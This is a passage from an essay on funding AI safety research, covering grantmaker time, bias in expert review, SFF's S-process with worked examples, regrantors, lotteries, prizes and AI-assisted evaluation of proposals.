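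A grantmaker who does understand an opaque field can use the same freedom to build it up. In 2026 Coefficient approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

### Is there really a shortage?

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has evaluated grants for SFF, doubted that limited time and knowledge have to hold back grantmaking. SFF hires people for a month or two, some without long experience in AI safety, and they direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient could do the same, and if it is harder than it looks, SFF may be doing harm. He named five organisations that could use an extra $10 million: Palisade Research, Apollo Research, METR, MATS and the Tarbell Center.

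Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can lack money because it wants other funders, because its next project falls below Coefficient's bar, or because its request is waiting until someone has time to read it. He also wondered whether SFF's evaluators would always have made the same choices with more time and context. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all five, most of them within the past year.

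Alexander's point is strong for organisations like these. METR and MATS have long public records, so a competent newcomer can see within a few weeks that they are worth supporting. In 2025 SFF recommended a total of about $2.8 million for four of the five. The same newcomer might be unable to judge a new theorem about agents. Short-term evaluators can therefore relieve the shortage for work that is easy to assess, and full-time staff could then spend more time on the rest.

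Another commenter estimated that about 1,400 people work on AI safety and about 50 make grants, which is 28 researchers per grantmaker. With ten people in a typical organisation, each grantmaker would be responsible for only about three grantees. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the ratio should instead count the people who could work on AI safety if somebody funded them. The grantmaker added that good renewals also involve advice and help with hiring. The commenter was not convinced, arguing that if there were one grantmaker for every researcher, surely some of the grantmakers should do research instead.

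Both sides left out the applicants who are rejected. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round of the Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute. More than 800 people or teams applied and 60 got grants, or about 13 applications for each grant. At that rate, a grantmaker with three grantees would also have to read 39 applications a year. If they were ordinary proposals that took 10 hours each, this would take 390 hours, about a fifth of a working year. If they were opaque proposals that took 60 hours each, it would take 2,340 hours, which is more than one person has. On these assumptions, there are plenty of grantmakers for ordinary proposals but too few for opaque ones.

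Other readers asked why Coefficient did not lower its bar for rigour. Coefficient has since shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The grant for Tsimerman's institute took 12 days from the first conversation. That is very quick for a subject few grantmakers can judge, but anyone can check Tsimerman's Fields Medal. A lower bar may help subjects that are hard for outsiders to judge much more when they have famous leaders.

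Outside reviewers seem a better idea. A commenter noted that funders in other fields usually get more expertise this way, though independent AI specialists may be hard to find. Two reviews at $2,000 each would add about 0.2% to the cost of Coefficient's average listed grant of 2025 and about 3% to that of a $140,000 theory grant. Even for the theory grant, $4,000 is much less than 60 hours of a grantmaker's time is worth, if that time is as scarce as Coefficient thinks.

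A more hostile criticism is that AI safety funders lack formal criteria. One rejected applicant, who had led a policy advocacy group, once ran public grant competitions for homelessness services. Judges in those competitions awarded set numbers of points for things like helping clients get health insurance, and everybody could see the scores. AI safety funders sent the applicant short letters with no scores. The Long-Term Future Fund did rate proposals from −5 to +5, but it had no written rule for what earned a 3. The applicant argued that without such rules, grantmakers would gradually favour research they enjoyed.

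Grantmakers mainly replied that if a funder rewards meetings with legislators, advocates will arrange pointless meetings, and that the benefits are too uncertain to quantify. One grantmaker once suggested measuring projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but later decided that grantmakers mostly have to rely on qualitative judgement.

A points system would probably make opacity worse, even if grantmakers could overrule the points by explaining why, as the applicant proposed. A funder can easily count the beds in a shelter, but anything it could count about a theory programme, such as its papers, is weak evidence of whether the theory is good. The applicant is right that written criteria would expose some arbitrary decisions, but they would be safer if they covered things like documentation and answers to criticism, and left named reviewers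 to judge importance. Some funders already publish criteria. The Alignment Project, for example, judged every application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability.

### How experts treat proposals close to their own work

Trusted experts are useful to grantmakers only if they judge fairly. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this during a real grant competition at a leading research university. They randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, creating 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs, and measured how close each proposal was to its evaluator's own expertise. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, and also to highly novel proposals.

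The lower scores experts give to proposals in their own subject may reflect flaws that outsiders miss, or experts may be too hard on ideas they know well. The scores alone do not show which. Either way, a funder should not compare raw scores from specialists with raw scores from generalists, since a proposal may score lower only because its reviewers understood it. The penalty for novelty is a separate problem, because a new programme could suffer from it even if every reviewer fully understood the proposal.

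In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li studied how reviewers' closeness to applicants affected grant review at the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers were better informed about the quality of projects in their own area, but also more biased towards them. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so a funder that excluded everyone with a connection could make worse decisions.

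Li's result and that of Boudreau and colleagues can both be true, though they seem to conflict. An expert may be harsh about an idea close to their own and still favour a colleague whose earlier work they know and use. In a community as small as agent foundations, nearly every competent reviewer will know the applicant, so disqualifying them all would be a mistake. A funder could instead ask reviewers to declare their connections, and could also add a reader from another community to ask whether the shared assumptions are reasonable.

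### Does legible work crowd out the rest?

One of Byrnes's commenters suspected a loop in which easy, publishable work attracts money, jobs and newcomers. Grantmakers' limited hours add another step to it. Some of the newcomers later become mentors, reviewers and grantmakers, who can judge work like their own quickly. That work then takes even fewer hours to fund, so the advantage that other work needs grows from six times to perhaps ten, even if nobody prefers legible work.

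There is evidence for parts of this loop. MATS received its first $250,000 from Coefficient in 2019, when it was a side project with five fellows, and now trains around 100 people at a time, so a grant can bring in many newcomers. One forum user had met two people who took jobs doing work they thought would not matter, because those were the jobs available, and burned out. An evaluator for an earlier SFF round advised applicants to have a legible story about their impact, because this made funding more likely.

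More money may strengthen the effect. Many employees of AI companies expect to become rich when the companies' shares go on sale, and some plan to give a lot away. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) predicts that busy new donors will by default give much of this money to "legible, safe choices" and miss small or strange opportunities. The prediction is plausible, though Mowshowitz was promoting an alternative.

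None of this shows that opaque programmes are in decline. That would take a count of applications, grants and jobs for each research community over several years. But recent grants show that difficult theory evidently does get funded when somebody with an outstanding reputation asks for money. Besides the money for Tsimerman's institute, Coefficient approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that aims to scale up rigorous alignment research. The Alignment Project funds mathematicians, learning theorists and economists. If the loop exists, it may favour well-known people more than easy subjects, and the main losers would then be unknown researchers with opaque ideas.

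### The S-process

SFF's S-process, short for simulation process, lets a funder rely on several evaluators who disagree. Each evaluator draws a curve for each application they assess, which gives the value of one more dollar at every level of funding. In the simplest case,

value of the next dollar = v × (1 − x/L),

where x is what the applicant has received so far, v is the value of its first dollar, and L is the amount beyond which more money would be useless. Software then spends each evaluator's budget in small steps, always on the application whose next dollar that evaluator values most.

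Suppose an evaluator has $150,000. For application X, v is 10 and L is $200,000. For application Y, v is 6 and L is $100,000. X gets the first $80,000, after which its next dollar is worth 6, the same as Y's first. The software divides the rest so that the next dollar to either application is worth the same. X ends up with about $118,000 and Y with about $32,000.

In a real round, the software gives all the evaluators turns, and each applicant's curve accounts for money from the other evaluators. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, which determine how much each can spend. The funder can also adjust the final amounts.

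The S-process helps opaque work because a single enthusiastic evaluator can fund it. If five evaluators value a theory group's first dollar at 0 and a sixth values it at 9, the average is 1.5. A process that ranked groups by average would favor anything all six find mildly useful over the theory group.

SFF's results for 2025 seem to show this. It had twelve evaluators, six in a main group and three each in groups focused on freedom and fairness. The freedom group provided $1,561,000 of the $1,607,000 recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and $1,002,000 of the $1,014,000 for PIBBSS. SFF also simulated an extra evaluator with everybody's average opinions. It gave nothing to these two theory-friendly groups, but provided most of the money for FAR AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which are better-known kinds of organisation. The order of payments may partly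 explain the zeros, since an applicant that has already received a lot needs the next dollar less. Most of the money for the two theory-friendly groups was also conditional on matching gifts from other donors. Some theory had wider support, as both the main group and the average evaluator backed the Eisenstat Research Program.

The process still depends on evaluators' hours. SFF told its 2026 evaluators to expect about 30 hours of work. One of them complains in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) about having to glance at 150 to 200 applications in a single hour, or about 20 seconds each. They also had to form opinions on at least 50. Even if all 30 hours had gone into those 50, each would have received 36 minutes. The evaluator thinks they read no application in full. Some evaluators also misunderstood the curves. One experienced person's curves implied that no applicant could use more than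 $1.7 million.

SFF replied that evaluators divided the closer investigations among themselves and only had to skim the other applications. Mowshowitz, who took part in the same round and still likes the process, spent well over 30 hours and felt he had far too little time. In 20 seconds, an evaluator can recognise a familiar name or a clear summary but cannot assess an unfamiliar idea.

Lightcone Commons uses the same basic method but lets evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise. This is better for opaque work, because an evaluator who knows one difficult field can spend all their time on it. Habryka expects evaluators to need 40 to 50 hours to start and 20 to 30 each quarter. The platform pays them 2% of the money they direct.

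When two people want to fund the same project, they split the amount they would both fund in proportion to their budgets. If their budgets are equal and the first would fund the project up to $100,000 and the second up to $150,000, each pays half of the first $100,000 and the second pays the remaining $50,000. In total, the first pays $50,000 and the second pays $100,000.

Habryka estimates that a funder needs about 50 hours to choose projects directly, about 10 to choose unfamiliar evaluators, and two or three to rely on their own evaluator. Judging people instead of projects saves time, but the funder may still be unable to tell a brilliant evaluator from a persuasive one. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* warns that evaluators will spend effort on making their recommendations legible and on recommending what the funder will like. Habryka replied that evaluators with different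 worldviews criticise one another, whereas a foundation's staff share a reputation and tend to present a united front.

That defence depends on how varied the evaluators are. The first seven on the platform included two from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who were informed judges of agent foundations work, but none of the seven had a listed role at a university. A sociotechnical researcher could well find the panel as opaque as theorists find Coefficient.

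Temporary evaluators also struggle to start new projects, since they can't promise money for next year. A funder that relied entirely on the S-process would have to wait for someone to propose what an opaque field needed.

### Regrantors and lotteries

A regrantor has a budget from a funder and can make grants alone. A regrantor who already understands an opaque programme needs few extra hours to assess it and does not have to convince a committee. On Lightcone Commons, a regrantor who gives a project $10,000 gets that money back if the project wins at least as much in the next round. Funders can then give more to regrantors whose choices turn out well.

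Suppose ten regrantors judge independently and each has a 20% chance of recognising a good but opaque project. The chance that at least one of them funds it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

If each of ten regrantors independently has a 5% chance of mistakenly funding a harmful project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Regranting therefore suits small, harmless projects better than ones that could do damage. It also favours people the regrantors know. Manifund, which uses regrantors, made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000. That is enough to let someone test an idea but not to sustain a programme.

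The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a group of 30 to 40 people in a similar way. They can make quick "speculation grants", and SFF reports that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one. In practice, someone in this group has to back an opaque application before the main evaluators will look at it.

A funder can use a lottery to choose proposals without relying on personal connections. Reviewers reject proposals that are clearly unsound and choose among the rest at random, as New Zealand's Health Research Council has done for some exploratory grants since 2013. A proposal that reviewers find hard to understand then has the same chance as any other that passes the first check. Experienced researchers in TASTE agreed so little about ordinary proposals that carefully ranking the middle of the pile may be little better than chance. They agreed much more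 about clear cases, so a funder could accept the outstanding proposals directly and draw lots for the others.

Reviewers must still judge which proposals meet the threshold, and an opaque proposal could fail at that stage. A lottery also rewards people for applying often. If each entry has a 20% chance, somebody with five entries has a 67% chance of winning at least once, and AI makes it easy to write five proposals, so a limit on entries would be essential. Nobody would award a $160 million grant by lottery, so lotteries are best for small first grants that give unknown researchers time to produce something a reviewer can check.

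### Panels and prizes

Specialist panels provide expertise that grantmakers lack. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 of its applications, helped those applicants refine their plans and budgets, and had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals. This is probably the most thorough process any AI safety funder has described, and it seems well suited to theoretical research.

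Even here, about 94% of rejections came at the first screen, before applicants could submit a full proposal. An idea that takes 20 pages to explain would be unlikely to pass that screen if the first reader did not know the subject. A panel also applies the standard of its members' own research community, which can exclude a rival programme as thoroughly as the economics panels did in Britain. UK AISI reduced this risk by funding work in several disciplines, but a government institute can afford reviewers that a small foundation cannot. Two or three funders could share a panel.

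Prizes let a funder wait until the work is finished to judge it. If a prize goes to whoever proves a stated theorem, the grantmaker does not have to decide whether a theorist's approach is promising. DARPA's speech-recognition contests worked for this reason. In subjects without proofs or tests, checking a result can still take many hours.

Prizes shift financial risk to the researchers. Suppose a project costs $80,000 and has a 20% chance of winning a $500,000 prize. On average it earns $20,000 more than it costs, but the researcher has an 80% chance of losing $80,000. People without savings cannot take that risk, so a funder would need to combine the prize with small advance grants. Somebody must also formulate the question before a prize can be offered for it, which is difficult in agent foundations because the hardest part is often finding the right definition.

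### AI evaluators

AI models could do the most to expand what grantmakers can evaluate, since they are cheap and can read everything. Grantmakers already use them. SFF's evaluators often worked from AI summaries of applications, and Lightcone Commons gives its evaluators AI tools and a generous budget for using them. TASTE found that models are still poor at choosing between research proposals, so for now it is more useful to ask whether they save human time on the right proposals.

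Language models could easily save grantmakers time on the wrong proposals. Suppose a model summarises a clear proposal and checks its budget, cutting the investigation from 10 hours to 2, but cuts the time for an opaque proposal only from 60 hours to 30. To justify the time spent on it, the opaque proposal would then have to be worth 15 times as much as an ordinary one, up from six times. If the model instead explained the background of a theory, checked its proofs and listed unanswered criticisms, investigating an opaque proposal might take 10 hours. With ordinary proposals still taking 2 hours, the opaque one would have to be worth five times as much.

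Summaries are especially risky for opaque work. A model that condenses 20 pages into one paragraph will tend to keep the motivation and lose the definition that the rest of the work depends on. A grantmaker could ask the applicant to correct the summary before anyone scores it. This would take the grantmaker almost no time and would shift some of the explaining to the applicant, who can usually do it fastest.
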